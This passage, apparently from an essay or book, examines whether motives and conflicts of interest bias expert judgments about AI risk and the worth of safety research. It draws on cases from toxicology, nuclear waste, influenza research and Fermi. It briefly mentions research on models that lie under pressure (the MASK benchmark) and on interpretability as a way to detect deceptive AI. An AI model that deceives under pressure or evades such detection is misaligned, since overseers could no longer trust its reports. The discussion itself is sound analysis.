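Whether a calibration score also rewards accuracy depends on its formula. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that always reports 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 95 percent and is right 95 percent of the time. The calibration error is zero for both,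 but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for the second. The more accurate model therefore scores about five times better on a measure meant to test calibration. On a test of general knowledge, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

These correlations don't show that anyone relabelled their work on purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that a paper may count as safety research because a famous safety researcher wrote it, and that applicants may describe ordinary work in terms that appeal to a safety funder. Their test can't distinguish either case from an honest mistake.

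A high correlation also doesn't prove that a field is useless. If a new training method raised every model's score by ten points, the models would keep the same order and the correlation would not change. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a method on one fixed model. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such norms tend to lapse. They give the example of robustness research, where later papers moved away from measures that had controlled for capability. Their sample also exaggerates the correlation somewhat. The smallest model had half a billion parameters and the largest had hundreds of times more, and almost any test will separate models that different in size.

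Some of the results were awkward for the people who published them. Dan Hendrycks, the last listed author, had helped create ETHICS and ImageNet-A, an image-recognition test that turned out to have a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy. He had also worked on WMDP, which did well. The group's broader conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, has much weaker support. They listed verbal arguments for and against each area and then presented the correlations, without first asking any theorist to predict them. Whether users like a chatbot's answers is also a poor test of a theory about much more powerful systems.

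The models in that study are now old, and later work has made it harder to divide benchmarks into those that measure safety and those that measure capability under another name. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy by testing whether models would lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, likewise describes capability and safety as only partly correlated. It adds that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability by substantially more than general progress would predict, which is some evidence that safety research can do what safety researchers claim.

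A benchmark's correlation with capability can also depend on how it is scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether the record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. Across 20 models from 2024 and 2025, general knowledge correlated at 0.76 with the official score but at only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless. The second correlation was 0.85 when the group had tested only nine models, which suggests caution about conclusions from small samples.

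The official score has a more basic fault, which is that a program that always answers "unsafe" outscores five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Such a program catches every unsafe record, and it is right about 52.7 percent of the time because that is the share of records that are unsafe. The formula combines those two rates as 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1), which is 0.69.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The 2024 study had already found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and one version of BBQ, and had criticized companies for reporting it as a safety result. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is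 still often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

To support the third link, a safety researcher who reports a higher benchmark score also needs to show that the score measures the gap she named and that her method raises the score by more than the next ordinary model would.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people. In 2020, Critch gave the field a score of 8 for helpfulness. He expected it to help developers judge their own systems and help outsiders hold developers to account. He thought its most important use might be to let rival companies and countries see enough of each other's AI to cooperate, and the papers he cited in support included one of his own.

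Over the next few years, many safety researchers took up mechanistic interpretability, which means working out piece by piece how a trained network computes its answers. Neel Nanda, who went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team, collected the arguments for it in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). For example, the work might expose a deceptive system before its release, improve the feedback people give during training, or make regulation easier.

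A long list of this kind is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the entries depend on the same links. If each link again has a 0.6 chance of holding, but the field has three independent methods of closing the gap, each with that same chance, then the chance that at least one method works rises from 0.6 to 0.94. The chance that the whole chain holds rises only from 0.08 to 0.12, because success still depends on the other four links. The risk must be real, the gap must matter, companies must use the result, and the side effects must be tolerable.

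Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticized the list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that catching deception by inspecting a network was out of reach, that preventing deception looked more workable, and that interpretability could speed up AI development. He also thought too many newcomers to AI safety were choosing it. His first two objections concern the third link, and his third concerns the fifth. The objections were mostly about what the tools would be able to do, so a committed insider could reasonably answer that the field was young.

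A Google DeepMind team that had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders changed its mind about them after comparing them with a simpler method. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept that people understand. In March 2025 the team reported that it had tried using these features to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier that reads the same internal activity, did better, including on requests unlike those in its training data. The team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

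That May, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. In December, he and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems, using measurable tasks to check whether a method was helping.

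These researchers compared their favoured tool with a rival that could beat it, published the result and changed their plans, which motivated cognition makes difficult. They still treated interpretability as important, but replaced their argument for it. That is reasonable if the new argument is better, but people also do this when they hold on to a conclusion after its original support has gone. The measurable tasks should help to distinguish these two cases, provided the team says in advance how poor a result would make it stop.

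Other insiders disagreed. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which set his company the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. In December 2025 Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the aim of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The field ended that year divided over what it could achieve. The negative result is strong evidence against one tool on one kind of task, but much weaker evidence about what a different tool might do in ten years.

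### Present harms and extinction

Researchers who work on present harms from AI, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion by the same people who put large sums into AI companies. Nature similarly complained in a 2023 editorial that talk of extinction lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate over regulation.

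Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms in two steps. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, puts executives in charge of the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from present harms. They asked whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

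ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the almost eightfold rise in generative AI investment in a year, to $25.2 billion, since it could have both attracted the money and caused the worry. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, also dominated policy debates, but usually by playing risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Public interest in AI ethics, as far as search data can measure it, had held steady or grown. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the charge was largely unsupported.

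They conceded that there could be some trade-off between reducing bias and preventing extinction. A regulator who wants to reduce bias might make companies clean up their training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might think is a waste of effort.

Their evidence is stronger against the claim that extinction has crowded out present harms than against the claim that it has drawn some attention away from them. Interest in AI ethics may have grown and still be lower than it would have been without the debate about extinction. One governor's decisions are weak evidence about other governments. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom they quote, also calls extinction by AI "very unlikely and speculative." If she is right, any attention it gets is wasted, whether or not interest in ethics is growing. Data on attention can't settle that dispute, which is about the first link.

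Swoboda and colleagues are not neutral either. Their coauthor Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His job is a good reason to check the analysis, which is easy to do because they set out its premises separately.

Some people who worry about extinction argue the reverse, that work on other problems matters little. Ren and colleagues quote one who dismissed concern about malicious users because once anyone builds AI with general human-level abilities, "we all die." Others, they report, say that questions about which values AI should have can wait until humanity's survival is secure. Ren and colleagues call both arguments dubious, although their organization, the Center for AI Safety, is best known for a public statement about extinction. Such dismissals have had much less scrutiny than researchers'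 claims that their own field matters.

Each side has an interest in its own accusation, because each would gain money and influence if the other's subject lost them. Either accusation could still be right, depending partly on what the two sides are competing for. A parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hours, so an hour spent on extinction leaves one less for privacy. Public concern has no such limit, and a person alarmed by one danger from AI may start to notice others. Counting hearings, grants and new research posts over the past decade would test both accusations better than search data do.

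Critch, whose main concern was extinction, thought that the two kinds of work could support each other. He gave fairness research 6 for helpfulness, twice his score for agent foundations, partly because it makes engineers think about society as a whole and partly because it shows governments that rules for AI are workable. He also praised Europe's data protection law as a first step towards public control over what technology companies do with data. Daniel Filan, another commenter, was less confident that one set of rules prepares the way for better ones. He warned that established companies often capture their regulators and end up with rules that favour them over newcomers.

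## Why people who build a technology may underrate its dangers

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he tried to explain why he had spent years giving little thought to whether that work was dangerous. Someone who builds AI and accepts that it is dangerous can lose their income, the freedom to work as they like, and the belief that their work has done good. Bengio wrote mostly about how hard it is to give up that belief.

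### Bengio's change of mind

By 2019 he had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of machines more capable than people. He wrote that he understood the argument but had not taken in what it meant emotionally for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe.

He also had arguments for not worrying. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that society would benefit a great deal from weaker systems first. The systems in his lab were too incompetent to seem threatening. Since human-level AI would probably work quite differently from anything he knew, he didn't see how anyone could design safety measures for it yet. He says these arguments are still common among AI researchers.

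When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than disappointed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, and he thought this probably came mainly from more computing power and more or better data, without a change to the basic design. He had also spent over two years on a training method that he thought might supply the deliberate reasoning chatbots lacked, so he had his own reason to think the remaining gap could close. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he wrote that he had shortened his estimate of the time left from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. He signed the letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

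The new estimate could explain much of the change by itself, because it is sensible to leave the problem alone for a while if dangerous machines are expected in 2080, but not if they are expected in 2033.

Bengio's psychological explanation mostly concerns the years before ChatGPT. Most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, he wrote, so they dismiss the thought that they may have contributed to something destructive, or find comfort in reassuring arguments. The best evidence for this in his own case is his statement that it never crossed his mind that some knowledge could be dangerous, or that some code should not be in everyone's hands. He could have considered this before ChatGPT, because physicists and biologists had argued about it for decades. But a busy scientist can also overlook this because his attention is elsewhere.

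His search for ChatGPT's failures is ambiguous too. It resembles the extra scrutiny people give unwelcome evidence, but AI researchers try to break every new system, including the ones they hope will work. He also gave up his old view within months, which is quick for someone who badly wanted to keep it.

Bengio's own account can't establish how much of his earlier calm was due to psychology. People don't observe the causes of their own opinions, and the agents in Moore's experiment, who knew that their role had influenced them, still greatly underestimated by how much. Bengio could also be overestimating psychology's influence, since someone who has changed sides may remember a reasonable view that turned out badly as a failure of nerve. He was writing in 2023 about what he had felt in 2019, so his letters or notes from 2019 would be better evidence. He acknowledges that biases are probably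 still affecting his thinking. He says he often thinks of his 20-month-old grandchild, and his feelings for the child could make him overrate the danger as easily as pride in his work could make him underrate it.

Money is a weak explanation in Bengio's case, since Time reported in 2023 that higher industry salaries had never tempted him away from his university. His mentor Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, left Google that spring to warn about AI, and Bengio told Time that they had reached similar conclusions without talking to each other. Both men had seen the same chatbots, which explains their agreement more simply than separate psychological crises in the same few months would.

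The third winner, Yann LeCun, had seen them as well and was not persuaded. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which could explain the difference, but three people are too few to rule out other explanations. LeCun had argued years earlier that people want power because they evolved to want it, and that engineers have no reason to build that desire into machines. He already worked for the same company when he first made that argument, so its age doesn't rule out bias.

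### The conflict-of-interest charge

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) argues that AI researchers in general have a conflict of interest that any ethics panel would flag, because their careers, reputations, funding and stock options depend on being free to develop AI. Yampolskiy wrote that they reasonably fear a first concession would lead to extra safety costs and perhaps eventually to a ban. He compared them with tobacco and oil companies, which denied the dangers of their products for years.

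Yampolskiy gives one piece of direct evidence. After a paper appeared on how people might deliberately create malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it because they were worried about its effect on AI's development and funding. This shows that those researchers had funding in mind, but not whether it affected their opinion of the danger. The comparison with tobacco and oil companies doesn't show biased belief either. If the oil companies knew better, as Yampolskiy says, they were lying, whereas a researcher engaged in motivated cognition believes what he says and would have no secret admission in his emails.

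Yampolskiy also quotes Baum's suggestion, in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), that some people might reject true information about superintelligence because it's hard to feel good about oneself if a computer may soon do everything better. Baum may be right, but this applies to translators and novelists as much as to computer scientists, so by itself it can't explain why people who build AI would worry less than people who don't.

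The incentives of AI researchers have also changed. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led British funders to cut support for AI, and researchers learned that extravagant predictions could lose them funding. They then had a selfish reason to avoid talking about superintelligence, but they also had a good reason, because the earlier predictions had been wrong. Today a company can attract investors by saying that its systems may soon outperform all humans, and some employees of AI companies call for a slower pace.

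Yampolskiy also has a stake, because he works on AI safety. He called AI researchers who don't specialize in safety the "wrong experts," and compared them with a cement expert giving advice on emergency exits. The comparison has some merit, but accepting it would give the most authority to people whose jobs depend on the risk being real. He was also inconsistent about whether majority opinion counts as evidence. He defined denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, but when sceptics said that most AI researchers were not worried, he answered that truth is not decided by vote.

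The main reply to the charge of bias is that sceptics have given reasons for their view. Yampolskiy himself lists more than thirty objections, including that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. He answers the second by saying that computer viruses are a very simple kind of malevolent AI, and that "just turn it off" has not been a practical solution to them. Readers can judge that answer without knowing who has a financial interest in AI.

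Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) were more cautious about motives in *AI Risk Skepticism*. They promise in the introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics," but later say they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda, and suggest that readers consider the possibility on both sides. They spend most of the survey answering arguments rather than discussing motives.

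In 2019, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, estimated a 90 percent chance that AI would go well by default. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed catastrophically, and he expected people to learn from those failures. He had no obvious career reason to play down the danger. Someone who builds AI could find his argument convincing for the same reasons.

Bengio also answers objections one at a time in his FAQ, which he says he wrote partly because he would like somebody to convince him that there is no need to worry. In reply to the objection that nobody could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, he says that he used to think exactly like this. He also proposes a poll that could show where a builder and a critic disagree. It asks for four probabilities, all assuming that governments don't introduce relevant new rules:

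- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately instruct one to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if so, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*). Suppose a builder answers 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The middle term is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.1, or 1.4 percent. A critic who answers 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20 percent. (The formula treats *B* and *C* as independent. If they tend to happen together, it gives too high a figure.)

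The critic's estimate of the danger is fourteen times the builder's, although they agree completely about how soon the technology will arrive. They disagree about malice, carelessness and defence. Building AI is likely to give the builder special knowledge of only one relevant question, which is how easily an instruction could go wrong.

### Toxicologists and their employers

Surveys of scientists in the same field with different employers give a more systematic test than one man's memories. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) asked toxicologists and members of the public in the United States about chemical risks, with main samples of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. One question was whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals means we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Among toxicologists,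 22 percent of those in industry agreed, compared with 48.9 percent in universities and 52.7 percent in government.

Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in a shorter version of *Intuitive Toxicology*, called this an "affiliation bias." They added that the industrial toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on people, but were no more confident than the others when the test found cancer.

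Two later surveys asked similar questions. *Intuitive Toxicology II* covered 150 Canadian toxicologists. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues wrote to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society and received 312 completed questionnaires. The table gives the percentage who agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and the percentage who agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will also cause it in humans.

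| Country and employer | Animal reactions predict human ones | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, industry | 68.2 | 42.1 | −26.1 |
| Canada, universities | 71.7 | 58.3 | −13.4 |
| Canada, government | 68.4 | 56.4 | −12.0 |
| Britain, industry | 51.7 | 29.7 | −22.0 |
| Britain, universities | 36.9 | 39.3 | +2.4 |
| Britain, government | 50.0 | 35.2 | −14.8 |

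The last column is more informative than a comparison of employers. In both countries, industrial toxicologists' confidence in animal tests fell further than anyone else's when the test indicated that a chemical was harmful, as it would if they wanted the chemical to be safe. If they simply thought that rats were a poor guide to people, they would have given low answers to both questions.

Industry toxicologists could also have had a technical reason to doubt animal studies. Experimenters often give animals very large doses, which can damage tissue and so cause tumours that a small dose would not. In the British survey, 85.5 percent of all toxicologists agreed that, partly for this reason, animal studies overestimate cancer risk. People in industry had more experience of testing products and may have seen more such results. Government toxicologists have no product to sell, but in Britain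 their confidence also fell by 15 points, which suggests that practical work on regulation and testing makes people wary of cancer findings. In Canada, however, government toxicologists answered much like academics.

The differences on the cancer question are also uncertain because the samples were small. About 116 industrial and 82 academic toxicologists answered the British survey. The difference between them was under 10 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13. The Canadian groups had between 37 and 60 people each. Chance could have produced either result alone, but is less likely to have produced a gap in the same direction in three countries.

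Selection into jobs is harder to rule out. British academics were more likely than industrial toxicologists to rate nuclear reactors and chemical pollution at work as moderate or high risks, by more than 15 percentage points. The gap was just as wide for alcohol and suntanning. Chemical companies have little interest in what their toxicologists think about suntanning, so the simplest explanation is that people who worry less about hazards in general are more willing to work in industry.

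The larger share of women among the academics (38.1 percent, compared with 22.9 percent of the industrial toxicologists) can't account for much of the gap, although women gave higher ratings than men to 27 of the 29 hazards. If women were 20 points more likely than men to call a hazard serious, a 15-point difference in the share of women would make the two groups' ratings differ by only 3 points. Differences in temperament between people who choose each kind of job could matter far more, but none of these surveys measured people's opinions before they chose. Slovic and colleagues concluded that affiliation effects exist and that finding their causes would take further research.

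### Nuclear waste and nanomaterials

Physicists and engineers have a more obvious stake in the danger of nuclear waste, because many of them helped to build the industry that produces it. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Even with field of research held constant, scientists at universities and in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organizations or for private laboratories.

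Controlling for field rules out the possibility that the gap between employers arises merely because universities employ more biologists, but it can't rule out selection within a field. A physicist who thinks nuclear waste is a disaster probably won't apply to a laboratory that works on reactors, and one who comes to think so after taking such a job may leave.

The gap between fields is also hard to interpret because physicists and life scientists know different parts of the subject, as do the economists and natural scientists in Nordhaus's survey. A physicist may know more about how likely a container is to leak, while a life scientist may know more about what the leak would do to a river.

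In 2007 Maria Powell published a study comparing scientists who developed nanomaterials with scientists who studied the materials' effects on health and the environment. Nanomaterials have structures so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. The developers mostly saw no new or large risks. The scientists who studied effects were more inclined to think that the materials could be dangerous in new ways and that nobody yet knew enough to be sure.

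Powell's comparison is the closest of the three to AI, where some people build systems and others look for ways those systems could do harm. But she relied on interviews, which are better for learning how people reason than for measuring how common an opinion is. Each group's training would also produce the difference she found, since materials scientists learn to check whether a particle works as intended, while toxicologists learn to look for its other effects. The scientists who study harms also had an interest, because a new kind of risk justifies new grants to study it.

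### Two estimates of the risk from influenza research

Both sides in the dispute over gain-of-function research on influenza published numbers. Scientists doing this research give a virus a new ability, such as spreading more easily, to learn how a pandemic might begin, but the research itself could cause one. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some of this work. Two months later Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre in Baltimore, published an estimate of the risk.

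One estimate was based on the record of accidental infections in American high-security laboratories, which suggested a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per laboratory per year. It used a 5 to 60 percent chance that such an infection would spread around the world. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work, or once in 1,000 to 10,000 years.

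They then multiplied by the number of people a pandemic might kill, and got an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. A reader can roughly reproduce both ends of that range. If a quarter of 7 billion people catch the virus and 1 percent of them die, the toll is 17.5 million, and 0.01 percent of that is 1,750. If a third catch it and 60 percent die, the toll is 1.4 billion, and 0.1 percent of that is 1.4 million. The death rate alone accounts for a factor of 60 between the two ends. The 60 percent rate is similar to the death rate among confirmed cases of H5N1 bird flu. Those cases may leave out many mild infections, and a virus that spreads easily between people need not be so deadly.

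Ron Fouchier, the Rotterdam virologist whose experiments had helped start the controversy, replied in 2015 that the average record of other laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own, where staff took many extra precautions. He reduced the starting risk for one precaution after another and concluded that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in about 33 billion years. His estimate of the risk is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

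The two sides disagreed about which past cases to count. Lipsitch and Inglesby treated Fouchier's laboratory as one of a large group with a known accident rate, while Fouchier treated it as a special case. The group's average may overstate the risk at an unusually careful laboratory, but such a laboratory has too short a record to show how much safer it is, so its director has to estimate this from the precautions themselves.

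Multiplying the failure rates of precautions is reasonable only if the precautions fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has six precautions and each stops nine accidents out of ten. If they fail independently, one accident in a million gets past all six. But if, in one accident out of a hundred, a tired or frightened worker breaks several rules at once and defeats every precaution, then at least one accident in a hundred gets through, which is at least 10,000 times as many.

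Anyone who estimates a very small risk also has to allow for the chance that their reasoning is wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier made a serious mistake, and that the true risk in that case is one pandemic in 10,000 years. The overall risk is then at least one in 10 million years. That is reassuringly small, but it is 3,300 times his figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he was wrong. This suggests that nobody should have accepted Fouchier's estimate as it stood, though it doesn't show that Lipsitch and Inglesby had the right number.

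Both sides had professional stakes. If Fouchier's opponents won, he could lose funding for the research that had made him famous. Lipsitch had helped found a group that called for such experiments to stop until someone had assessed the risks, and he favoured other kinds of influenza research, which could compete for the same money. Inglesby's centre existed to reduce biological threats. Each man's estimate suited his position, so dismissing interested parties would have meant dismissing all three. Fouchier probably knew his laboratory's precautions better than anyone else in the debate, but a director who has chosen and trained his own staff may find it hard to imagine how they could fail.

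### Fermi's ten percent

Early in 1939, physicists had just learned that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard feared that this could lead to a bomb, because if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, it would cause a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, his colleague at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility. By Szilard's later account, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it.

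Bengio quotes Szilard's explanation of his disagreement with Fermi. Szilard wrote that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Bengio credits Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, with the general point that caution in scientific inquiry is very different from caution in making decisions.

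A physicist who announced that chain reactions were possible when he thought the chance was only ten percent would expect to be wrong nine times out of ten, and his colleagues would rightly stop listening. But a ten percent chance can be enough to justify a precaution. If a precaution costs $1 and prevents a $100 loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1 percent. So Fermi could have been right about what a scientist should claim, and Szilard about what a government should do, even if they agreed on the ten percent estimate.

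An obvious career motive would have led Fermi to rate a chain reaction as more likely, since one would make his specialty enormously important. He may also have had a motive to play it down, because Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results secret and Fermi, like most scientists, preferred to publish. The story also comes mainly from Szilard. But we can understand why Fermi called a ten percent chance remote without supposing that he was protecting anything. He later led the team that produced the first controlled chain reaction, in December 1942.

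An AI researcher who dismisses extinction as speculative may, like Fermi, have a sizeable probability in mind. Asking for a number, as Rabi did, is a good way to find out. If the researcher answers "one in a million," the disagreement with people who warn about extinction is over how dangerous AI is, and motive may or may not have influenced the figure. If the answer is "about five percent," the two sides may largely agree about the danger and can argue about what a five percent chance requires anyone to do.

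## How much an interested expert's opinion should count

Wiblin also made an argument that would hold even if Matthews had been right about who was worried. Wiblin asked readers to imagine that chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors were alarmed about AI but computer scientists were not. The outsiders would have no selfish reason to worry, yet hardly anyone would find their worry more convincing than a computer scientist's. Many people had treated computer scientists' lack of concern as a reason not to worry. A critic who dismisses worried experts as self-serving and worried outsiders as ignorant, Wiblin wrote, makes his view "unresponsive to anyone else's judgement." He thought it natural for experts to notice a new danger first, as he supposed physicists had with nuclear weapons.

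A commenter replied that researchers in any field can be expected to believe in its great significance, and that from the outside "they sort of all sound the same." On this view, experts who say that the fate of the world depends on their field may be right, but their saying so is weak evidence. (The commenter added that officials would not believe in atomic bombs until months before Hiroshima. That is wrong, since the US government had been spending heavily on the bomb since 1942.)

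Wiblin and the commenter are both partly right. An opinion is evidence to the extent that people would be more likely to give it if it were true than if it were false. Having a stake in the answer usually reduces that difference without removing it.

### What one opinion is worth

The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing an opinion if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false.

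Suppose a reader is considering 100 fields and thinks that 10 of them are vital to reducing AI risk. Insiders call their field vital with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.6 if it isn't, so they say this of 9 of the 10 vital fields and 54 of the other 90. Of those 63 fields, 9 are vital, or about 14 percent. Informed outsiders, who understand a field without working in it, call it vital with probability 0.5 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't, so they say this of 5 vital fields and 9 others. Of those 14 fields, 5 are vital, or about 36 percent.

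| Opinion | Probability if the field is vital | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the field is vital, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider says it is vital | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Insider denies it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% |
| Informed outsider says it is vital | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 36% |
| Informed outsider denies it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 6% |

The insider's praise is evidence, as Wiblin said, but the commenter is right that it is weak. Wiblin's choice between computer scientists and chefs leaves out the informed outsider, whose praise is the strongest evidence. A chef who knows nothing about AI is about as likely to worry about it if it is safe as if it is dangerous, so the chef's worry has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leaves the reader's estimate at about 10 percent.

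Wiblin was right that a critic can't ignore experts only when they are worried. If computer scientists were equally likely to worry whether or not AI was dangerous, they would also be equally likely to stay calm, so neither reaction would be evidence. But a critic can give their worry less weight than their calm without being inconsistent. In the table, an insider's praise raises the reader's estimate from 10 percent to 14 percent, while an insider's denial lowers it to 3 percent.

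The numbers are invented, and the most important one is the 0.6. A historian could estimate it by taking fields that turned out not to matter much and finding what share of their researchers had called them vital. If that share were 0.9, the insider's praise would be worthless. The share was evidently lower at the NIH, since Li found that committees did slightly better by listening to reviewers who favoured their own area but knew it well.

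### Ten insiders who agree

Insiders read the same papers and apply to the same funders, so whatever misleads one has probably misled the others. Agreement among ten insiders is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their opinions independently. If the opinions were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the reader could multiply the ratios to get 1.5^10, or about 58, which would raise the chance that the field is vital from 10 percent to 86 percent.

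Suppose the insiders in a field that isn't vital are equally likely to share an enthusiasm for it or to be sober about it. Each insider calls the field vital with probability 0.9 if they are enthusiastic and 0.3 if they are sober. The average is 0.6, so one insider's praise counts exactly as much as before. If ten insiders all praise the field, it is almost certainly not a sober one. It could still be either vital or merely enthusiastic, and ten insiders are equally likely to agree in both cases.

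The likelihood ratio therefore can't rise above 2, and the reader's estimate can't rise above about 18 percent, however many insiders agree. One informed outsider who agreed would raise the estimate to about 36 percent.

### Checking the argument

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. One of Wiblin's commenters accused Matthews of something close to it, complaining that his remark about computer science majors attacked the people and not their argument.

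An expert's motives matter when a reader knows only her opinion. If a computer scientist who favors formal verification publishes a proof, and the reader works through it and finds no mistake, her career hopes have no bearing on whether the proof is correct. The reader no longer needs to estimate how often people with her interests make such claims.

An argument can pass every check and still mislead because of what its author left out. The computer scientist might list eight projects in which verification prevented a serious failure. A reader can confirm all eight without learning that twenty other projects ran out of money. Her motive doesn't refute the list, but it is a reason to look for projects she omitted.

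Readers have to rely on testimony when they lack the training to follow an argument or when the evidence is secret. Secrecy is a growing problem in AI because the people who have used an unreleased model mostly work for the company that will sell it. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, acknowledged this in a hostile message to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI: "I don't see what you see in the lab" (reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). Someone in his position needs to know which opinion would benefit the people who can see the evidence.

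### Motives on both sides

A critic can find a selfish motive for almost any opinion about AI risk. A warning can bring donations to a safety organization or make a company's product look powerful. Reassurance protects the company's sales and its researchers' freedom to work as they like.

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that openly works to speed up AI, criticized the case that Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI make for extreme danger. In an online argument about this early in 2026, one reader objected that the founders stood to make a great deal of money from AI. Another replied that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the donations that fund those salaries would probably stop if the two men announced that the risk was low.

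MIRI's defenders replied that its salaries were ordinary for the AI industry, and that a founder of Mechanize might become a billionaire. But a large prize isn't always the stronger incentive. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If so, a 1 percent chance of earning a hundred times as much raises expected well-being by 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05, while a certain doubling of income raises it by ln 2, or about 0.69. MIRI's smaller but steadier rewards could then have more influence, although startup founders may not value money this way.

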